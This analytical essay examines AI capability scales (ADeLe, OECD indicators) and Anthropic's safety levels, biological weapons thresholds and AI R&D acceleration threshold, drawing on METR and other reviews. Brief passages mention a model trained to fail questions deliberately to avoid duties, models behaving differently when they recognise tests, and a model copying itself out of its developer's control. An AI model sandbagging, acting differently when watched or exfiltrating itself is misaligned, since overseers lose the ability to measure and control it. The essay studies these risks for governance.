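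ADeLe has much better evidence behind it than the OECD indicators, but this version covers only text. The OECD indicators also cover vision and robotics, where a policymaker may prefer a rough expert judgement to no rating.

### Human difficulty, the top level and machine raters

Both schemes define difficulty by reference to people, but what is hard for people may be easy for a machine. Any computer can multiply two ten-digit numbers, which few people can do in their heads. The OECD defends its approach by arguing that human abilities change slowly, so its scales should last longer than benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues say they chose abilities without assuming that people and AI share the same mental structure. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that a moderate set of basic abilities may be common to humans, animals and machines. This argument helps to justify the list of abilities but not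 the order of the levels, which comes from human success rates. The order mostly held for these 15 language models, but it might not hold for other kinds of AI.

ADeLe's top level is also too broad to separate the strongest models. As *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains, 5+ covers every demand beyond the rubric's highest example. The battery has few questions that hard, and the best models still answer many of them correctly, so any ability score above 5 is an extrapolation. The 2025 preprint proposes a second rubric to divide the 5+ questions into levels from 5 to 10+. This would separate stronger models, but the higher levels would be harder to tie to human ability. Under the paper's formal definition, checking level 10 would require samples of ten billion people, which is more than are alive.

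Another concern is that GPT-4o's ratings of the questions may reflect its own weaknesses, because it was also one of the 15 models tested. It was the most predictable of the 15, even for the two methods that didn't use its ratings, so the ratings may not be the reason. Data cleaning may have contributed to its predictability, because Zhou and colleagues removed about 12% of the questions when two AI graders could not confidently agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. They accept that this may have biased the selection. In a manual check of 100 of the remaining grades, 98 were correct.

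They also repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3, whose ratings agreed with the human consensus almost as well (0.83) and predicted success about as accurately. So the results probably don't depend on quirks of GPT-4o. The two models could still make the same mistakes, because developers train language models on much of the same text. If both rated a question as demanding because language models often get it wrong, the rating would predict failure well but would no longer measure what the rubric describes. More ratings by human experts would help, especially at the upper levels, where some questions were beyond the expertise of the paper's raters.

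### If the levels had consequences

No level on either scheme appears to have triggered a legal duty or a safeguard yet. The OECD suggests its indicators could help show which levels of performance raise safety concerns, but it sets no limits. Zhou and colleagues propose using ADeLe to send each question to the most suitable model, refuse questions beyond a model's ability, and support safety audits. Hernández-Orallo, the paper's senior author, has joined the scientific panel of the EU AI Office, but that doesn't mean the office has adopted the scales.

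A single company would gain little from gaming the OECD's ratings, because they describe the whole field. ADeLe would be easier to game, since its questions and ratings are public. A developer could train a model on the questions to raise its score, or train it to fail some of them if a high score brought extra duties. ADeLe's unusualness rating is meant to account for memorised questions, but it would be out of date once the questions entered the training data. A regulator could prevent much of this gaming by writing new questions, rating them with the same rubrics and keeping them secret.

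## Anthropic's AI safety levels and the biological weapons threshold

Unlike a high score on the ADeLe scales, which has no consequences for a model's developer, Anthropic's AI safety levels (ASLs) set out how strictly the company must guard a model against misuse and theft. The best-documented case is the threshold for biological weapons, which led Anthropic to adopt stricter safeguards in May 2025.

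### From rating models to rating safeguards

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In that version, each level covered both a type of model and the safeguards it needed. The table follows the summary in Kasirzadeh (2024), *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

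| Level | Type of model in the 2023 policy |
|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Narrow systems, such as chess programs, with no clear catastrophic risk |
| ASL-2 | The general-purpose models of the time, which might give unreliable information about bioweapons |
| ASL-3 | Models that pose a substantial CBRN risk or have a low-level ability to replicate on their own |
| ASL-4 | Models that pose much higher risks and outdo the best humans in some areas of concern |
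| Beyond ASL-4 | Provisional, perhaps including models that could fully automate scientific research |

When each model had a single level, becoming dangerous in one area would have raised the model's overall level. Anthropic separated capability thresholds from safeguards in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). "ASL" then meant only a set of safeguards, and the thresholds determined when a model needed them.

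Anthropic could match safeguards to particular abilities. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model that passed the lower weapons threshold needed ASL-3 protection against both misuse and theft. A model that could do an entry-level researcher's job needed only the ASL-3 protection against theft.

In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. It explained that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Anthropic thus came close to conceding that the models cannot be ranked by any single property.

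Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the future levels because the company had found it "overly rigid" to list controls in advance for abilities nobody had seen yet. The policy now describes the argument a developer should be able to make, such as a strong case that using or stealing the model won't make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic still uses the name ASL-3 for safeguards it already has. It had revised version 3 four times by July 2026.

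### The laboratory analogy

Anthropic loosely modelled its levels on the US biosafety levels, which run from 1 to 4 and specify how laboratories must contain the organisms they handle. Microbiologists separately classify organisms into risk groups by how dangerous they are. The 2024 split therefore gave Anthropic's scheme the distinction between hazard and containment that biosafety already had.

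The World Health Organization later moved away from fixed levels. In the fourth edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2020), it explained that pairing risk groups with biosafety levels had misled people into thinking that an organism's risk group determined the laboratory's level. The risk also depends on the procedure and the competence of the staff. The manual therefore starts from a risk assessment, and laboratories add heightened or maximum measures to a core set if the assessment shows they are needed. The manual still grades these measures, and the US has kept its four levels.

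Version 3 of Anthropic's policy resembles the WHO's approach, but Anthropic has much less evidence to base an assessment on. AI developers have nothing for catastrophic misuse comparable to laboratories' decades of records of accidental infections.

The analogy is weak in other ways too. A laboratory keeps an organism in a sealed room, whereas Anthropic sells access to its models. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the 2024 version, adds that the original policy was about "containment", which was supposed to cover a model copying itself out of the company's control, and that the 2024 policy covered only "security".

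Kasirzadeh points out that biosafety levels stop at 4, while ASLs had no upper limit. An open-ended scale could encourage developers to put off safety measures until a vague future level. It could also suggest that safeguards can always keep up with capabilities, which may be false.

### ASLs as a measure of risk

Kasirzadeh treats the 2023 policy as a measurement model, in which catastrophic risk cannot be observed directly and the ASL is an ordinal estimate of it. The indicators are an AI model's abilities, its results on specific tests and in red-teaming, where testers try to get harmful behaviour out of it, and the setting in which people use it. The scheme succeeds only if the levels reflect the risk and different evaluators assign a model the same level.

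One objection is that Anthropic assessed each model separately, while an attacker can combine several models that are each below the threshold. The 2023 policy also counted only disasters that a model "directly caused", which would leave out AI's contribution to an arms race, for example.

Another objection concerns the definition of a catastrophe, which Anthropic illustrated with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the two are meant to be equally bad, they imply a value of about $100 million per death. Kasirzadeh found no rigorous justification for the figures and warned that a company could argue for a higher death toll in the definition to be assigned a lower level.

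Kasirzadeh also notes that red-teaming can't prove a model safe, because testers can try only a tiny share of possible requests, and that developers need to be accountable for classifying a model at too low a level. One remedy would be to tie a developer's financial obligations to the accuracy of its classifications. This would be hard to apply to catastrophes that haven't happened, but it addresses a real gap in accountability, because under version 2.2 Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision on whether a model was safely below a threshold.

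### How the biological threshold changed

Since March 2025 Anthropic has had two weapons thresholds. The lower one concerns people without specialist training, and the higher one concerns expert teams.

| Version | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | A substantial CBRN risk | Undefined |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Meaningful help with CBRN weapons for someone with a basic technical background | None |
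| 2.2 (May 2025) | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them | Substantial uplift to the CBRN programmes of moderately resourced states |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | The same help, but only with chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Significant help for threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 |
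| 3.3 (May 2026) | Unchanged | The ability to replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon that could be as harmful as COVID-19 or worse |

Assessors can interpret words like "meaningful", "significant" and "substantial" in many ways. In version 2.2, Anthropic made the lower threshold more precise by asking assessors to compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. These hypothetical attackers have funding and up to a year, but start without specialist knowledge.

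The fixed baseline has an advantage over the percentiles in Levels of AGI, because the threshold stays the same as public tools improve. But it gets harder to test every year, since participants in a trial would have to work without anything that has appeared online since 2023. Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison was "hard to make in practice".

Anthropic also admitted that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold, and said it kept a confidential list of worrying abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. The secrecy is reasonable, since the list could guide an attacker. Anthropic planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. But any assessor without it would be using a different rubric, so a public study of how well raters agree would be difficult.

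The May 2026 revision lowered the damage required to cross the higher threshold, from far worse than COVID-19 to about as bad, but raised the required ability, from significantly helping a team to replacing its scarcest experts. Neither version is stricter in every case. A model that gave experts significant help with a weapon far worse than COVID-19, without replacing any of them, would cross the old threshold but not the new one. The reverse is true of a model that could replace the experts needed for a COVID-scale weapon.

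### Activating ASL-3 without a positive finding

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The tests in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) included questions about bioweapons and trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire them. They also covered long virology tasks, interpreting laboratory images, and evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give the kind of help described in the lower threshold.

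Version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. "ASL-3" therefore meant that the company had not shown that Claude Opus 4 was safely below the threshold, not that it had found the model to be above it. Two equally capable models could get different safeguards because Anthropic had better evidence about one of them. That makes the level a poor measure of capability but still a sensible decision rule, since omitting safeguards on a dangerous model does far more harm than applying them needlessly.

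By 2026, Anthropic described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results were not convincing evidence that the risk was high either.

A made-up example shows why a test can stop being informative in this way. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous. Dangerous models pass a quick biology test 99% of the time, and harmless but knowledgeable ones pass it 90% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 4%, so the test was useful while models were failing it. If the model passes, the chance rises only to 32%.

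The label can also be inaccurate about the safeguards. The main ASL-3 protection against misuse is a set of classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the company disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its biological classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Contractors are a smaller group than the public, and Anthropic knows more about them, so the danger was probably lower than a reader might infer from the number. Still, the ASL-3 label did not accurately describe Anthropic's practice in those exchanges.

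### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on the lower threshold would come from people working in a laboratory, because answering questions about biology is different from doing it. In a laboratory trial between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or the internet alone (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The novices attempted tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material.

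The models made no significant difference to the main outcome, which was completing the core set of tasks. In the AI group 5.2% completed it, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

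These results are some evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, and that benchmark scores had overstated how much they would help. But they don't rule out a worrying effect, because only about four people in one group and five in the other completed the tasks. A 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 10 percentage points in favour of the internet to 7 in favour of AI, and a 7-point increase would have doubled the completion rate.

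The trial also differed from the scenario in Anthropic's threshold. It lasted a few months, while Anthropic's hypothetical attackers have up to a year. The comparison group had the internet of 2025, while the threshold uses the internet of 2023 as its baseline. And novices still learning to use a chatbot may get less help from it than a determined attacker would.

A null result can show that the model tested was probably below the threshold, but even a much larger trial would not show whether later models are, so they need new evidence. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, developers had replaced the models in the study. An extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported had the same problem. Its results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

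Actual misuse is one kind of outside evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). The case suggests that the threat is real, but it is weak evidence about the lower threshold because that threshold concerns people without specialist training.

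### Tests that miss what a model can do

Under-elicitation occurs when a test fails to reveal an ability the model has. Evaluators may write poor prompts, give the model too few tools or attempts, or test a version that refuses to answer. An attacker with more patience could then get results that the evaluators never saw.

Allowing more attempts can greatly increase a model's measured success rate. A model that solves a problem on 20% of its attempts will probably fail if evaluators let it try once. If they let it try ten times and keep the best answer, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Keeping the best answer exaggerates the danger when an attacker can't tell which answer is right, as may happen with a laboratory protocol. But evaluators who allow only one attempt will miss abilities that an expert could exploit.

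In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. It judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated those abilities to be low, and said it had begun to track such gaps systematically. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required evaluators to test models without the safety training that makes them refuse, and to consider what a realistic attacker could add, such as better prompts or further training.

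Anthropic also disclosed that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety buffer its first policy required. The policy called for a sixfold margin in effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic improvements. Anthropic was supposed to retest its models after every fourfold increase. A model just short of the warning point, at one-sixth of the dangerous amount, could therefore reach at most two-thirds of that amount (4/6) before the next test.

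The calculation works only if evaluators can predict how abilities grow with compute, and Anthropic concluded that they could not. It replaced the buffer with a general requirement to show that models were sufficiently far from a threshold. Two weeks earlier, Kasirzadeh had recommended a larger buffer. Anthropic had a good reason to drop the sixfold figure, which it couldn't measure and which would have been falsely precise, but that uncertainty was also a reason to want a larger buffer.

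Better elicitation may not be enough, because models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

### Findings on the higher threshold in 2026

Anthropic now calls the two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1. CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, has been much harder to judge.

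The difficulty was already clear with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June for a small group of vetted organisations. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the next two versions. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, noted how heavily the evidence depended on labor-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Human exercises are probably closer to the real threat, but they are slow, and their small samples make it hard to detect differences between models.

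The findings on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, show how hard it is to combine the results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to complete one of two scenarios with the model's help, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other on rare-earth elements.

| Evidence from the exercise | Result |
|---|---|
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the reports without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 |
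| Participants who said they could not have finished in time without the model | 27 of 32 |
| Highest score for feasibility | 3 out of 10 |
| Quality of the model's judgement | Frequent subtle failures, such as overestimating how novel an idea was |

Assuming an eight-hour working day, participants did 15 days' work in two days, or 7.5 times as fast. But the feasibility scores suggest that even experts working with the model did not produce plans likely to succeed.

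The wording of the threshold determines which result matters more. In version 2.2, Anthropic listed "substantially accelerating existing processes" as one way for a model to cross the higher threshold. A 7.5-fold speed-up in planning would have been relevant to that, although the exercise did not include building anything. Since May 2026 the threshold has been about replacing scarce experts, so the low feasibility scores and poor judgement matter more.

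Mowshowitz agrees that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 but asks what result would have led Anthropic to decide otherwise. Without a cut score, each model can do modestly better than the last and still be judged below the threshold. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

A cut score could combine more than one number. Anthropic could state before an exercise that it would treat the threshold as crossed if, for example, independent graders gave at least two of the reports a feasibility score of 6 or more. The numbers would be partly arbitrary, as cut scores always are, but stating them would commit Anthropic to how it would interpret the evidence before it knew the results.

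### Commitments, and the price of changing them

The strongest argument for the ASLs is that they encourage safety work, and it has little to do with measurement. Anthropic describes its policy as an internal "forcing function" that made safeguards a condition of launching a model, which gave staff a reason to build them in time. It says the ASL-3 requirements pushed it to develop more accurate classifiers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's first policy.

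Anthropic is judging its own policy here, and nobody knows what safeguards it would have built without the policy. Still, the account is plausible, because a company under commercial pressure can easily put off work on safeguards, and a deadline linked to a model's abilities makes delay harder even if the threshold is vague.

A commitment has this effect only if abandoning it would hurt the company that made it. Anthropic originally presented its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if necessary. It removed that language in version 3. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund worry that this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and a footnote in the earlier policy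 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

Williams and Freund viewed version 3 negatively at first but became more positive. They think honesty about constraints is better than a promise Anthropic won't keep, and they value the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic has to explain its overall assessment of the danger. Their main reservation about the reports is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

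They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so could have required very expensive safeguards or a pause. Version 3 reduces this incentive. If a model reaches CB-2, Anthropic must extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more types of use, identify the most worrying threats and share policy recommendations with governments. Anthropic recommends much stronger security across the industry but does not commit to adopting it alone. These milder consequences make it easier for a company to report honestly that a model has crossed a threshold, but they also put less pressure on the company to build safeguards.

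Some of Anthropic's revisions look like learning rather than gaming. In 2024 the company decided that a model's ability to replicate on its own, at the level it had first specified, did not justify ASL-3 safeguards, so it downgraded that threshold to a checkpoint that would trigger more testing. It has also added to its obligations, for example with the higher weapons threshold it introduced in March 2025.

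The May 2026 revision is more awkward because of its timing. Anthropic changed the novel-weapons threshold on 26 May, "to better track the threat model of concern", and launched Claude Mythos 5 two weeks later (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the new wording covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts and omits other ways a model could help produce a novel weapon.

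Anthropic's threshold as it stood in April had two conditions. The model had to significantly help threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and the weapons had to be capable of far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic's own description of Claude Mythos 5 comes close to the first condition, but the finding about uplift does not establish whether the model meets the second. It is therefore unclear whether the model would have crossed that threshold.

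Anthropic probably understood the threat better after studying a model that was close to the threshold, but that is also when a company has most to gain from changing the threshold. Outsiders can't tell from the wording alone which reason led to the revision, so its timing doesn't prove gaming. Test publishers face a similar problem when they replace one version of an exam with another, and they address it by linking the two sets of scores. Anthropic could do the same by judging the first model after any revision under both the old and new wording and publishing both verdicts.

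## Anthropic's threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI research and development (R&D) is a doubling of the pace of progress, whereas its biological weapons threshold depends on how assessors read words like "significant". Anthropic treats the doubling as a warning sign because AI models could speed up the creation of better models, so that dangerous abilities arrive before safeguards against them exist. In November 2026, Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold.

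### What has to double

A single model could meet the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic doesn't think its newest model is close to that. The other route is through the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains what the version of the policy in force since July 2026 requires:

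- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as two years would bring at baseline.
- The automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.

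In February, Anthropic described the doubling as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the growth of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities.

A simple model in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows that the two readings are far apart. Cotra works at METR, which reviewed Anthropic's evidence, but took no part in METR's assessment of the company's pace. In the model, capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute adds *c* a year and algorithms add *m*, both on a log scale, the baseline pace is *c* + *m*. Doubling that pace without faster growth in compute requires algorithms to add 2*m* + *c* a year, which is 2 + *c*/*m* times their old rate. Cotra puts this multiple at about 2.5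 to 3, which matches the formula if algorithms contribute between one and two times as much as compute.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that progress takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast at first, and perhaps 10 times as fast once they have used up the easier ideas. If *c* equals *m*, doubling researchers' productivity would raise the overall pace by only about 20%, since (1 + √2)/2 is 1.21.

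Several widely quoted figures therefore have little direct bearing on the threshold. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), of METR, assumed that the code was as good as before and inferred that researchers' total output had more than doubled, though others at METR disagree.

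Surveys of productivity are also hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a fourfold gain could mean Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but worked four times as fast. The post considers a gain that large very unlikely. By October, staff voting with emoji in Slack polls said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This is close to Cotra's estimate of 10, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

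### A survey of 16 employees

In February 2026 Anthropic was instead asking whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job. It decided that the model could not, but conceded that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. The model had done so well on most of the automated tests that they were no longer informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

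METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer, "Unlikely", covered any chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%.

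Five people initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Nobody who gave a low answer had to defend it. METR pointed out in its original review that one of the five never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. The survey's introduction also told staff that their answers would help rule the next safety level in or out, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

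METR's earlier randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects accurately. It nevertheless agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, because months of public use and METR's own tests had produced no sign that the model could automate research. It recommended a "below 1%" option, a larger sample and leading indicators such as algorithmic efficiency.

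METR also objected that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a large acceleration. If AI ran all the experiments while people chose the research direction, progress could still become much faster. Unlike a survey about replacing staff, a threshold based on pace covers that case.

### From "less than a factor of 2" to 1.97

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the updated threshold. Anthropic said its leading indicators showed an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". According to SiliconANGLE, it considered the threshold unmet but was less confident of this than before.

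The private version was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

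"Less than 2" accurately describes 1.97, but it is informative only if the measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the indicator had a standard error of 10%, which would be precise for this kind of estimate, a reading of 1.97 would leave about a 44% chance that the true value was above 2. The public wording placed the estimate below the threshold but left out how close it was.

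METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

### METR's October estimate and three share filings

From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

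The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

| Analysis of the index | Acceleration since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
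| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding newer, unreleased internal models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. These models make it harder to believe that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old pace, as one could argue from the public models alone.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised METR's finding as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. The summary omits two of METR's qualifications, the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

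Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public. It submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it twice. Zinner compared the three versions and the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is dated the day before the second amendment.

| Date | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
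| 2 November | It had missed such an acceleration in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November (system card) | Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, on the basis of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

The last two statements are compatible, because Anthropic can expect future models to double the pace of progress even though Claude Mythos 5.2 has not. But they show some confusion about the construct. A pace of progress is a property of a series of models and the company that builds them, so a single model can only contribute to doubling it, and the three conditions don't specify how large that contribution must be.

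### An even chance of a doubling

METR attached no probability to its range of 1.3 to 3. Suppose we treat it as a 90% interval that is symmetric on a log scale, which is a natural choice for a ratio. The calculation is short:

1. The centre is √(1.3 × 3), or 1.97.
2. The distance from the centre to either end is ln(3/1.97) = 0.42. In a normal distribution this is 1.645 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.25.
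3. The threshold is ln(2/1.97) above the centre, or about 0.05 standard deviations.
4. The chance of exceeding 2 is therefore about 48%.

This result is almost uninformative. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to use 2 as a sharp boundary, so two careful assessors with the same evidence could reach opposite verdicts because one put the central estimate at 1.9 and the other at 2.1. Cotra read METR's public report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic based its determination on future models.

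### The same data on different scales

More data would narrow the interval but wouldn't fix a problem with the scale itself. Suppose a company's best model scores 100 on an index, then 110 a year later and 130 the year after. The gain rose from 10 points in the first year to 20 in the second, so the pace of progress doubled. The table shows the same models on two other scales, the logarithm of the index and the length of task a model can complete. The second scale assumes that task length doubles with every 5 points, as it roughly did when Epoch AI launched its index.

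| Scale | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | Second year's gain divided by first year's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 100 | 110 | 130 | 2 |
| Logarithm of the index | 4.61 | 4.70 | 4.87 | 1.75 |
| Task length (start = 1) | 1 | 4 | 64 | 20 |

All three scales rank the models in the same order, but whether the company met the threshold depends on the scale. The company falls below the threshold on the logarithmic scale.

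A claim that progress has doubled therefore requires an interval scale. The scale doesn't need a true zero, because replacing each score *x* with *ax* + *b* multiplies both years' gains by *a* and leaves their ratio at 2. But relabelling the scores in a way that stretches one year's gain more than the other's changes the ratio.

METR's results show that this is a practical problem. As Brinsa reports, changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty produced the estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from this assumption or from the choice of which models to include.

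Anthropic's wording partly avoids this problem by expressing progress in years. Suppose an otherwise identical company did all its research without AI. If Anthropic reached in one year a capability that the other company took two years to reach, the pace would have doubled, and an ordinal scale would be enough to tell when their capabilities were equal. Because no such company exists, Anthropic and METR have to compare recent gains with earlier gains lower on the scale, so they need to know that a point represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

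Anthropic could fix this more simply by stating in the policy, before it sees the data, which index and version it will use and how it will fit a trend.

### Choosing a baseline

The ratio also depends on which of Anthropic's two baselines is the denominator. Suppose an index now rises by 30 points a year. If Anthropic would have expected 15 points without AI, progress has doubled, but if the fastest sustained pace without AI was 18 points, the ratio against that baseline is only about 1.7.

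METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers may have the same cause, if Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

Epoch AI found that several measures of capability began to rise faster around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, which further complicates the choice of baseline. If the acceleration came from a human discovery, it belongs in the baseline as an example of how fast people can make progress without AI, which makes the threshold harder to reach. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

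AI assistance during the baseline period would bias the ratio the other way. If AI tools had already made progress 10% faster in those months, a measured acceleration of 1.9 would be about 2.1 (1.9 × 1.1) compared with a baseline without AI. Anthropic can no longer observe what its research would be like without AI, so the AI-free baseline will become more hypothetical every year.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

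METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause. One researcher said they were trying far more ideas because AI could set up experiments that used to take a day or two each. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

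Even with perfect data, the percentage would be partly arbitrary, because the effects of the causes multiply. Suppose AI alone would make progress 1.6 times as fast and hiring alone would make it 1.25 times as fast, so together they double it. If we count AI first, it raises the pace from 1 to 1.6 and accounts for 60% of the increase. If we count hiring first, AI raises the pace from 1.25 to 2 and accounts for 75%.

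Anthropic's vague wording is therefore a better choice than a number. "Substantial" covers 60%, 75% and METR's 80%, and "plausibly" lets the company act without settling the matter. A requirement that AI cause at least 70% of the acceleration would have looked more rigorous but led to another dispute that nobody could resolve.

### Late evidence and hidden evidence

Benchmark scores are lagging indicators. By the time a few new models reveal a faster trend, the research behind them is finished, and staff may already be using those models to build the next ones. The benchmarks are also becoming saturated. This is why the words "or expect" matter in the rule and METR asked for measures taken earlier in the research process.

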